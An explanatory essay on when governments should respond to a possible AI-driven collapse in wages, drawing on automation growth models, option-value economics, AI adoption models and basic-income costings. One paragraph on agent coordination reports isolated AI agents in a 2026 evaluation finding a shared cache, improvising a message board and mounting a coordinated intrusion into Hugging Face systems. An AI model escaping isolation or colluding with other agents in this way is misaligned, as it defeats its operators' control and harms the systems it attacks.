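# Waiting or acting early: how governments might respond to a possible technological Singularity

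## What a Singularity would do to the economy, and what governments would have to decide

A technological Singularity, in the economic sense, is a sudden transition in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. Nobody knows whether or when this will happen. If it does, wages could fall steeply within a few years while total output grows much faster than before. Governments can wait to respond until the transition is visible, or they can adopt costly measures beforehand that may never be needed. Economists have modeled the transition in some detail, but they disagree about whether it will happen, how fast it would be and what it would do to wages.

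### Three senses of the word

The oldest sense of "Singularity" concerns machines more than economies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design a better machine could set off a chain of improvements. In the popular version, a single mind improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that this version is almost certainly wrong.

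Economists more often use "Singularity" to mean explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, roughly ten times the growth rate of today's rich countries. In some growth models, output reaches infinity in finite time. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that this is physically impossible. They expect growth to rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical rate of improvement in computing hardware.

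The third sense is full automation of work, meaning that the economy no longer needs human input. This can happen without the other two. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do every job, including research, and finds that growth is fast but steady, not explosive. Self-improving AI could also exist in a laboratory for years with little effect on employment if firms could not put it to use.

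The third sense matters most for the timing of policy, but only if the change is sudden. A society can rebuild its schools, pensions and taxes a generation at a time if human labour loses its value over sixty years, but not if this happens over five. "Singularity" without qualification means this sudden automation of most or all work. "The transition" is the period between the first large loss of demand for human work and a new settled economy.

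### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the whole path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. They break human work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for each. At any moment, machines can do tasks below a certain level of complexity, the frontier, as well as people can, while only people can do the tasks above it. Technical progress raises the frontier. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of effort in any of them holds back the rest, much as a restaurant with ten cooks and one waiter serves few dinners.

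Φ is the share of tasks below the frontier, K is the stock of capital and L is the number of workers. Early on, firms put all their capital into the automated tasks and all their workers into the others. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. As long as K/Φ is larger than L/(1 − Φ), labour is the scarcer input and a worker earns more than a unit of capital.

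Further automation now raises output by moving a task from scarce workers to plentiful machines, which pushes wages up. It also crowds the displaced workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is larger initially, but it weakens as firms spread their capital over more tasks, while the crowding gets worse as fewer tasks remain that only humans can do. Wages therefore rise, peak and then fall. When Φ reaches K/(K + L), labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

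The model's formulas give the following figures for a simple case with one unit each of capital and labour, productivity of one, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 (a lower elasticity means the tasks depend more on one another).

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
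| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages peak when machines can do about 30% of tasks, well before output stops rising. With more capital, the peak comes later and the drop is steeper. Korinek and Suh consider an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend more strongly on one another. Wages there rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. A finance ministry tracking wages in that economy would see them rise until shortly before they collapsed.

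These figures assume a fixed capital stock. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra machines make the remaining human tasks scarce again. Wages over time therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there is an endless supply of ever harder tasks, then with the paper's parameter values wages rise indefinitely as long as the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 18% a year.

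Full automation can happen in finite time only if task complexity has a limit. It may have one, because the human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a most complex task that any person performs. If the automation frontier starts at complexity I₀ and grows at a steady rate g, it reaches a maximum I_max after ln(I_max/I₀)/g years. From then on, wages equal the return to capital however much people save, because workers are no longer scarce in any task. If complexity has no maximum, or if society chooses to keep enough jobs for humans (Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges), full automation never happens.

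The simulations use dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was five to twenty years away. In the twenty-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the aggressive, five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. The parameter values imply that wages fall to about 64% below their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once capital has caught up. The five-year timeline is an input to the simulation, and the paper does not estimate how likely it is.

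Restrepo is more optimistic about pay. He argues that total wages after AGI cannot be lower than before, because workers could always separate from the AGI economy and produce in the old way. But this holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Korinek and Suh's model, part of today's wage depends on the machines workers use, and under full automation the owners of those machines can earn more by using them elsewhere. In both models, once automation is complete, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, and nearly all income goes to the owners of the machines.

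### Sudden or gradual

The argument for rapid growth is that firms can build machine workers, whereas human workers take about twenty years to raise. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the hardware to match one worker costs about $15,000, an economy that saves a fifth of its output could grow more than 30% a year by investing in more AI workers, even with no further technical progress. This assumes AI that can flexibly replace an average employee, which is disputed. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against much confidence in that figure.

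Restrepo argues that the speed of the transition depends on whether computing power or the methods for automating work are scarce. If the methods exist but computing power is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise during the transition. If computing power is plentiful but the methods are missing, each new method spreads as soon as someone discovers it, and workers who lose their last remaining task take an immediate pay cut.

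Several bottlenecks could slow growth. Because tasks complement one another, a few that are hard to automate can hold back the whole economy. Checking the machines' work may be one of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, describes a model by researchers at three American universities in which the cost of automating falls exponentially while the cost of verification stays tied to human biology. Land, energy and minerals are also harder to multiply than software. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist, but object that people who invoke them rarely work out how much growth they would still permit. That objection is fair, but it does not establish how much growth is possible.

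Physical work is another reason for delay. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (September 2024), Korinek judged that robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away. He added that AGI would probably design such robots if people had not done so first. Office work might therefore be automated well before plumbing and nursing, though nobody can say with confidence how long before.

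*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) makes a newer argument, about teamwork. It argues that organisations compete in markets, and that testing one AI agent alone is a poor guide to what a firm of such agents could do. Its model separates competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (how well agents work together). In its worked example, the most productive firm has 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 members, where y is the team's average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a firm of six, and 0.97 gives one of about 57. Greater competence does not change these sizes. Above a score of 1, the model sets no limit on firm size, and a single giant firm of AI copies can take over a large market.

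Present systems seem to be well short of that. Imas and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks across benchmark workflows, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Those figures are old for this field, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, however, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared cache, improvised a message board, and mounted a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of control, which it was, but it also suggests that large groups of agents can already act together, though not on the task their operators set.

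Weak coordination is a better reason to expect job losses to start late than to expect them to be gradual. When Imas and colleagues hold coordination fixed and raise task skill, mixed firms cut their human specialists a few at a time. When they hold skill fixed and raise coordination, AI-only firms begin to undercut human firms at a coordination score of about 0.85, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero at once. They present these runs as illustrations of a mechanism, not forecasts. Even so, a calm labour market today doesn't rule out an abrupt change later.

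As of December 2026, AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of separate cognitive tasks, and developers run thousands of agents in parallel on open problems in mathematics. The wider economy has changed much less. Imas and colleagues see no large effect on employment or market structure, though start-ups have become leaner and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising. Growiec and Prettner cite some researchers who argue that AGI already exists, but add that its transformative economic effects have yet to come. The forecasts they collect for when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work better than people range from 2027 to 2047.

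The economist Tyler Cowen describes strong AI as a continuum in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), and doubts that there is a discrete moment to wait for. In an excerpt from the talk, published on Marginal Revolution as *My talk at DeepMind* (2026), he expects more leisure and no mass unemployment, since many jobs will still require humans. He asks how long this will take but does not settle the question, which is the main one for a government deciding when to act.

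### What governments could do

Governments have many possible responses. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies, and a separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title compares twenty-four. Most of these policies fall into a few groups.

Cash support is the most familiar option. A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test. A negative income tax, which the second DeepMind paper favours, pays people with low earnings and tapers off as they earn more. Either would directly replace lost wages. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) report a common worry that recipients would depend on the state's continued willingness to pay once their labour no longer gave them bargaining power. They do not think this worry is decisive, because rich countries already support many people whose work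 has little market value, above all the elderly.

Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages, so a fall in labour's share of income would shrink the tax base needed to fund such payments. Taxes on capital, AI companies or computing power would have to replace the lost revenue. A tax specifically on automation would also slow it somewhat, which a government might or might not want.

Public ownership is another way to capture the same income. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska does. Universal basic capital gives each citizen their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control over productive assets each gives citizens, with basic income near the bottom and personal shareholdings well above it. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like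 land, and sharing the returns.

Retraining helps workers move from automated tasks to tasks that machines have not taken over. In Korinek and Suh's model, its value depends on how many such tasks are left. While labour is still scarce, a displaced worker who learns a new trade can earn a good wage. Near full automation, the same worker would compete with more and more others for the few tasks left. After full automation, the only work left to retrain for is work that people insist on having done by other people.

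Governments could instead act on the cause by slowing automation. Korinek and Suh find that a slower pace could bring workers significant gains but would mean giving up a growing fraction of output. A country that slows down alone may lose business to others, and Erdil and Besiroglu think that effective restraint would generally need lasting global coordination. The scenario *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* dismisses the scenario's premise as absurd, mainly on economic grounds.

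### Waiting, acting early and preparing

Wait-and-see means making no costly policy change until there is evidence that the transition has begun. A pre-emptive response means putting a costly policy into effect before there is such evidence. Preparation lies between the two and means doing the cheap part of the work early and leaving the expensive part until later. With a basic income, for example, a pre-emptive government starts paying next year. A preparing government drafts the law and builds a register and payment system, but pays nothing yet. A wait-and-see government does neither, though it may still watch closely for signs of the transition. Korinek, who argues for early preparation, lists things to watch: research breakthroughs, new products, the use of AI across the economy, and financial markets.

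It is harder to tell when the transition has begun than the definition suggests. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with abundant capital, wages keep rising until machines can do more than four fifths of all tasks. A government that waits for pay to fall would therefore get an early warning if Imas is right, but a very late one in Korinek and Suh's scenario.

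The word "waiting" is also ambiguous, because a government can delay its policy or delay the spread of the technology. Putting off a basic income while firms automate leaves officials less time to prepare, whereas holding back automation while they build the basic income gives them more. A cautious person may well consistently want to hurry the policy and delay the technology. Someone who expects large benefits from AI and trusts governments to improvise might prefer the reverse.

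The two policies also differ in whether they can come late. A government can begin cash payments after wages have fallen, although some people will have gone without in the meantime. Slowing a transition is no use once it is over, so a slowdown has to be at least partly pre-emptive. Growiec and Prettner give a reason for caution about the technology that does not apply to a basic income. They expect any transfer of key decisions from people to AI to be irreversible, and in their model a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to forgo such AI if the risk of human extinction cannot be reduced to zero.

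## When waiting for information pays

A government weighing a costly policy usually compares its expected benefits with its expected costs, but this leaves out the possibility of deciding later, when people know more. Two papers put a value on that possibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied activities with uncertain environmental costs, such as building on wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The city could wait ten years and still build the road, but it could not bring the forest back after building it. Henry proved that planners who substitute average values for unknown ones will take the irreversible step too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

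### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with two periods. Suppose nobody has built on the land in the first period. Its second-period benefit will be B₀ if it stays wild and B₁ if someone develops it, and both are unknown today. A planner who settles the second period in advance can only pick the option with the better average, which yields max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), where E means the expected value. A planner who waits, learns the true values and then picks the better option gets E[max(B₀, B₁)] on average. The option value is the difference:

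E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

It is never negative, because the planner who waits can always do what the other one would have done.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the same idea for business investment, and Fisher shows that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. In their version, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the factory costs $1,000, the interest rate is 10%, and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal odds. If the firm builds today, its expected sales are worth $1,100, which is $100 more than the factory costs, so the factory passes the ordinary test. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has gone up, and then makes $650. Because the chance of that is one half, waiting is worth about $295 today, after discounting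 by a year. The firm should wait, even though building now is profitable, and the option value is the difference of about $195.

Waiting helps the firm because, in the bad case, it avoids building a factory it would regret. The firm would have no reason to wait if it could sell the factory back at full price, or if it already knew next year's price. Fisher stresses that the firm must also learn something by waiting. A finance ministry that puts off a basic income for five years and learns nothing in that time has postponed the spending but gained no option value.

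Option value here means the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept of option value, which, unlike theirs, depends on people disliking risk. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis still uses their term.

The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Most policies can be adopted on a larger or smaller scale, and later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning makes it sensible to commit more now. In one, a firm buys machines before it knows what its product will sell for, and hires workers afterwards. If it expects to learn the price before hiring, it may want more machines, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the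 Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases mostly disappear once flexibility is properly defined, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. For governments too, spending nothing is not always the most flexible position, since some early spending adds to the choices available later.

### Harm that cannot be undone

An investment that cannot be recovered favours delay, but Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental damage can also be irreversible, which favours acting early. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. But if the company does nothing and the smoke turns out to be deadly, nobody can undo the damage. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it is biased towards policies with sunk costs and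 against policies that prevent permanent damage.

Pindyck explains the effect of each irreversibility by asking what news would cause regret. A government that has spent heavily on clean equipment regrets it after good news about pollution, because it no longer needs the equipment. A government that has let a long-lived pollutant build up regrets it after bad news, because it can tighten the rules but cannot remove what is already in the air. By the same test, a government would regret an expensive AI programme if the technology stalled, and would regret not having one if the transition came and some of the harm was permanent.

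In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider a case where doing nothing is the irreversible step, which they call a "sin of omission". Their example is a lake polluted with nutrients. After the pollution stops, algae stay abundant for years because the nutrients are now in the algae. Trout may never return, even when the water is nearly clean, because another species has taken their place. If the authorities had stopped the pollution earlier, the trout would have recovered, though perhaps slowly and incompletely. The authorities also do not know in advance where the point of no return is.

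In this model, the option value of acting is the value of later information if the government has acted, minus its value if it has not. New information is useful while the lake is healthy, because the government can keep protecting it or relax the rules, but it changes nothing once the lake is past saving. Option value therefore favors whichever choice leaves more options open, and it can be a reason to act early. Economists have tried to work out which irreversibility matters more for carbon emissions, starting with models such as the one in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), and the answer depends on the assumptions.

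### A worked example

This example is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The transition comes with probability p. A policy costs C and prevents a loss of L if it is in place beforehand. A government that waits pays C only if the transition comes, but then prevents only a fraction r of the loss, called the recoverable share.

Acting now costs C for certain. Waiting costs p × [C + (1 − r)L] on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

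C(1 − p) > p(1 − r)L

The left side is the expected saving from not adopting a policy that turns out to be unnecessary, and the right side is the expected harm that a late response fails to prevent. The results below use C = 1 and L = 20.

| Probability of the transition (p) | Waiting is cheaper if r is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | any value |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
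| 50% | 0.95 |

At a probability of 10%, acting early passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, with an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. But waiting is better if a late response can still prevent 80% of the loss, because waiting then costs only 0.5 on average. If a late response can prevent only 30%, waiting costs 1.5 on average, so acting early is better. At a probability of 2%, the government should wait because the expected benefit of acting early is only 0.4, which is less than the cost.

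The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If L is 100 instead of 20, waiting at 10% pays only if r is above 0.91, and even at 2% r must be above 0.51. The share of the cost that is sunk also matters. If the government could recover half its money on learning that no transition was coming, the threshold at 10%, with L back at 20, would rise from 0.55 to about 0.78, because acting early would put less money at risk.

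The example assumes that the government learns nothing until the transition starts, and then learns everything. Real signs would probably come earlier and be harder to interpret. An early warning would let a government that had waited respond while r was still high, but a false alarm would lead it to respond unnecessarily.

Discounting strengthens the case for waiting, since both the late payment and the unprevented harm lie in the future. If the transition is ten years away and the discount rate is 4%, the threshold at 10% falls from 0.55 to 0.31. Risk aversion raises the threshold, because a loss of 20 units that falls on people who have just lost their wages is worse than twenty separate losses of one unit.

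Disagreement about p is harder to deal with. Suppose two officials agree that r is 0.7, but one puts p, the probability of the transition, at 2% and the other at 30%. The first should wait and the second should act, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. If they split the difference at 16%, the threshold is about 0.74, just above 0.7, so they should act. Nobody can measure r for a transition that has not happened.

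### Learning as time passes

In the example, information arrives on its own. Two formal models describe where it comes from while a new technology is spreading, and they lead to different conclusions about how fast the technology should spread.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, or cyberattacks that disrupt production. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows as the technology improves. A planner who is indifferent to risk decides when each sector should switch.

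The planner learns about the risk as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to strike in any year, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. Using the technology more does not speed up this learning. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value of what the sector would then lose.

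In a numerical example from the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%, and the discount rate is 4%. As long as no disaster occurs, their formula gives the following path.

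| Years elapsed | Remaining probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The safest sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up only once the planner is fairly sure no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, except in the early years. One reason is that its potential damage also grows faster. The other is that when growth is close to the discount rate, output in the distant future counts for nearly as much as output today, so a delay of a few years matters little.

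This result depends heavily on the gap between growth and the discount rate. At the start, the most dangerous sector would lose the equivalent of about 336 years of current output if it got stuck with a harmful technology growing at 2.6%, and about 2,050 years at 3.8%. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future becomes infinite. A Singularity would break that condition. In Korinek and Suh's fast scenario the economy grows by 18% a year, so the 40 or 60 years in the table are not a timetable for AI.

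The assumption that damage grows as the technology improves matters just as much. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep damage fixed in their *Online Appendix* (2024), the result reverses. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that damage is more likely to grow with capability for many of the dangers people expect from AI. That is convincing for cyberattacks but less clear for mass unemployment, since a more productive economy would also have more to share with those who lose their jobs. The main results also assume that the damage in each sector is at least as large as the new technology's entire output there. That is a strong assumption about lost wages if owners and governments can redistribute the output.

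### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies directly to Acemoglu and Lensman. He calls their kind of learning "lab learning" because it can happen without anyone using the technology. His own model has two periods, and people find out about harm only by using AI. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if no one adopts AI and learns for certain whether it is harmful if everyone does.

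Suppose that b is 1, d is 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first (these numbers are again invented). Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If the planner can learn from use and withdraw AI later, the limit rises to about 39%. (The January 2024 draft of the paper prints the formula for this limit with a sign reversed; 39% follows from the paper's payoffs.) A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance of harm should therefore adopt AI everywhere at once. It will probably do no harm, and if it does, the planner can withdraw it after one bad period.

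If adoption is irreversible, the planner should be more careful. Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with and without learning. At a 20% probability of harm, an optimist, meaning a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, would adopt it everywhere if learning were impossible. If the planner can learn from use, they should start with about 69% of the economy, which leaves the rest free of AI if the news is bad. At 27%, the planner is a pessimist, who would reject AI without learning but should try it in about 45% of the economy if they can learn.

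| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| Time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two models therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, it is best to go slowly if adoption is hard to reverse and the planner is optimistic. They differ mainly in how people discover harm, and Acemoglu and Lensman concede that in practice early adoption may either increase the risk or help people learn. They suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

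Which kind of learning is more realistic depends on the harm. Laboratories can find out whether a model will help someone write malware. Gans argues that they are much worse at predicting how people will change their behaviour once a technology is widely used. Generative AI in schools might discourage students by making assessment harder, or it might help them through personal tuition, and a short trial may not show which effect is larger. The effect of AI on wages is also hard to predict because it depends on how many firms automate, how much capital they have and where displaced workers go. A test of one system in one office reveals little about it.

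Using the technology may not reveal a wage collapse in time either. Both models assume that a lack of observed harm is evidence of safety, which may be wrong for wages. In Korinek and Suh's economy with abundant capital, wages keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so a planner who followed the updating rule in either model would grow more confident as the danger approached. The effects of automating a tenth of all tasks are a poor guide to what happens when machines can do nine tenths of them. Learning from use works better for harms that appear early and grow in proportion to use, such as fraud, than for harms that start only at a threshold.

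### What the models imply for the timing of policy

Slowing adoption requires early regulation. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Governments should therefore restrict adoption at first and loosen the restrictions as years pass without a disaster. A government that waited for evidence of harm before regulating would allow the fast adoption that the restrictions are meant to prevent.

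The ideal instrument in the model is a separate tax on using the technology in each sector, highest where firms ignore the most damage and where switching back is hardest. Regulators would need to know a great deal to set it. A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt, and the most dangerous sector may be the first to adopt. Another option is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones must wait until a set date. In the model, some version of the sandbox is provably always better than no regulation, as long as firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. For work, this might mean letting firms automate accounting freely while delaying automation in sectors where mass layoffs would do the most lasting damage, though someone would have to identify those sectors in advance.

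Gans's model supports later restrictions, at least where adoption is reversible. Firms use AI, and the government watches and steps in if harm appears. The model assumes that the government can withdraw AI as soon as it knows about the harm, so r in the worked example is close to 1 for everything after the first period. If firms have already closed departments and lost the people who knew how to run them, r is lower, and the case for allowing use before restricting it is weaker. Gans recommends funding several designs of AI, so that a safer one is available if the dominant one proves harmful.

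In a companion paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability suits harms that a court can trace to one firm. No single firm causes a fall in wages across the economy, so a court could hardly order one AI company to compensate every worker whose pay has fallen. The threat of liability also shares some drawbacks of early regulation. Gans cites research showing that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

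Gans considers spending that reduces the damage from AI, such as social security and education, and describes it as a form of insurance, though neither model includes a basic income or any other support for people who lose their jobs. In the numerical example, if such spending halved d from 4 to 2, AI would be worth adopting without any learning at up to a 50% chance of harm instead of 25%. The planner would also have less need to learn, since a mistake would do less damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or other factors can prevent misuse. A country therefore has less reason to slow AI down if it has already built ways to protect its workers.

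## Whether a richer economy would make a late response easy

Protecting workers may be much easier to afford after the transition than before it. Machines that replace workers would also multiply output, so a basic income of fixed real value would take a smaller share of that output. Governments can send out cash fairly quickly once they decide to. If all this is right, a government gives up little by waiting.

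The economists who come closest to this argument still want governments to act early. Korinek thinks "a small sliver" of the extra output could compensate the workers whose labour loses value and still leave the owners of the machines richer than before. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, write that redistribution should in principle be easy once machines have made labour redundant, but they want governments to start a small basic income now.

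### What a basic income would cost

The US poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000 a year. Paying that to all of the roughly 342 million US residents would cost about $5.5 trillion, or 17% of the country's output of roughly $32 trillion. If output rose tenfold while population and prices stayed the same, the same payments would cost 1.7% of output. The net cost would be lower in both cases, since many recipients would pay some of the money back in tax.

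Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put all US taxes at about 25% of output, so today the basic income would take two thirds of what federal, state and local governments collect. They calculate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all existing taxes. By the same method, paying for the basic income would add 26 percentage points to that rate today, but only 2.6 points after a tenfold rise in output.

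A poverty-line payment is far less than most workers earn. Labour now receives about two thirds of output, so replacing everyone's current pay in full would take about two thirds of output today but a little under 7% if output rose tenfold, which the country could then afford.

Another advantage of waiting is that high taxes would do less economic harm later. Their main harm today is that they discourage people from working, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that this matters less as machines take over production. Korinek and Juelfs add that benefits aimed at the poor are currently better value than payments to everyone, but that the difference shrinks once most people need support.

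Still, making a late response cheaper only slightly strengthens the case for waiting. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of the transition, waiting was better if a late response could still prevent more than 55% of the loss. If the late response costs only a tenth as much, that threshold falls to just over 50%. The change is small because a government that waits has only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay at all. A richer economy would help much more if it let a government that responds late prevent more of the harm, and that depends on what happens in the first few years.

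### Job losses may come before the abundance

In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years. Output then grows 18% a year, but still takes 14 years to rise tenfold. The table shows the cost of the poverty-line payment in the meantime, as a share of output.

| Years of growth | 4.3% a year | 18% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 16% | 12% | 10% |
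| 5 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 9% | 1% | under 1% |

The slowest rate, 4.3%, is U.S. growth in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Growth in the two quarters before that was 2.5% and 2.2%, according to the BEA's official statistics (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). Even at 4.3%, the economy would take 55 years to grow tenfold.

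Few families could wait that long. Korinek and Juelfs report that the median US family's net worth is only about two years' income, and that 47% of families own no stocks, directly or through funds. After two years of 18% growth, the payment would still cost 12% of output. That is a smaller share than today, but still a very large new programme for a government to finance during an upheaval.

Growth could also be slower at first. In the simple case of Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed stock of machines, wages fall by almost a third and output rises by only 16% when automation spreads from 30% to 50% of tasks. Weinzierl (2025) applies the same point to taxes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, arguing that if AI displaces workers without much growth, the state needs other sources of revenue even more.

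A government could borrow to cover the gap. Two years of payments would add about a third of today's output to the public debt, which looks small next to an economy ten times as large. But Korinek notes that interest rates may rise along with expected growth. If the government paid 18% interest while the economy grew by 18%, the debt would not shrink relative to output. Lenders would also have to believe the boom was coming.

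A late payment can replace lost income fairly well, but some of the harm from losing a job, such as the damage to a child's schooling, is hard to repair with money. Korinek and Juelfs cite a survey of research linking job loss to worse physical and mental health, family disruption and poorer school results for workers' children. They also note that retirement tends to make people happier, so the harm seems to depend largely on how society treats people who don't work. Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would be enough, and would rather subsidise work that people find meaningful.

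### Land and energy may become more expensive

The 1.7% figure assumes that $16,000 still buys what it does today. Korinek suggests that housing, energy and food may all become more expensive relative to other goods. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog essay on inequality after the Singularity, likewise predicts that land on Earth will "balloon in value" if the population grows and spreads into space.

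In one of Korinek and Lockwood's models, the economy produces output with machines and a fixed resource such as land, and the resource always earns the same share of output. If output rises tenfold, so do rents. If a fifth of a poor household's budget ultimately pays for land, through rent and the price of food, the household would then need 2.8 times its current budget to live as it does now, and the basic income would cost about 5% of output instead of 1.7%. If land took half the budget, the basic income would cost about 9%.

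The basic income would still be cheaper than it is today, and people would find ways to economise. Korinek mentions skyscrapers as an earlier response to expensive land, and nuclear fusion as a possible source of energy. The state could also tax the rising rents. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on unimproved land because they do not reduce the amount of land, and extend the idea to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets. They warn that officials may mistake a resource that is scarce for now for one that is fixed. People may find more rare earths if they have a reason to look, and a heavy tax would weaken that reason.

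### Taxes when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood worry that tax revenue may fall just when people most need redistribution. They calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. If α is the share of output that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise, the maximum as a share of output is

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

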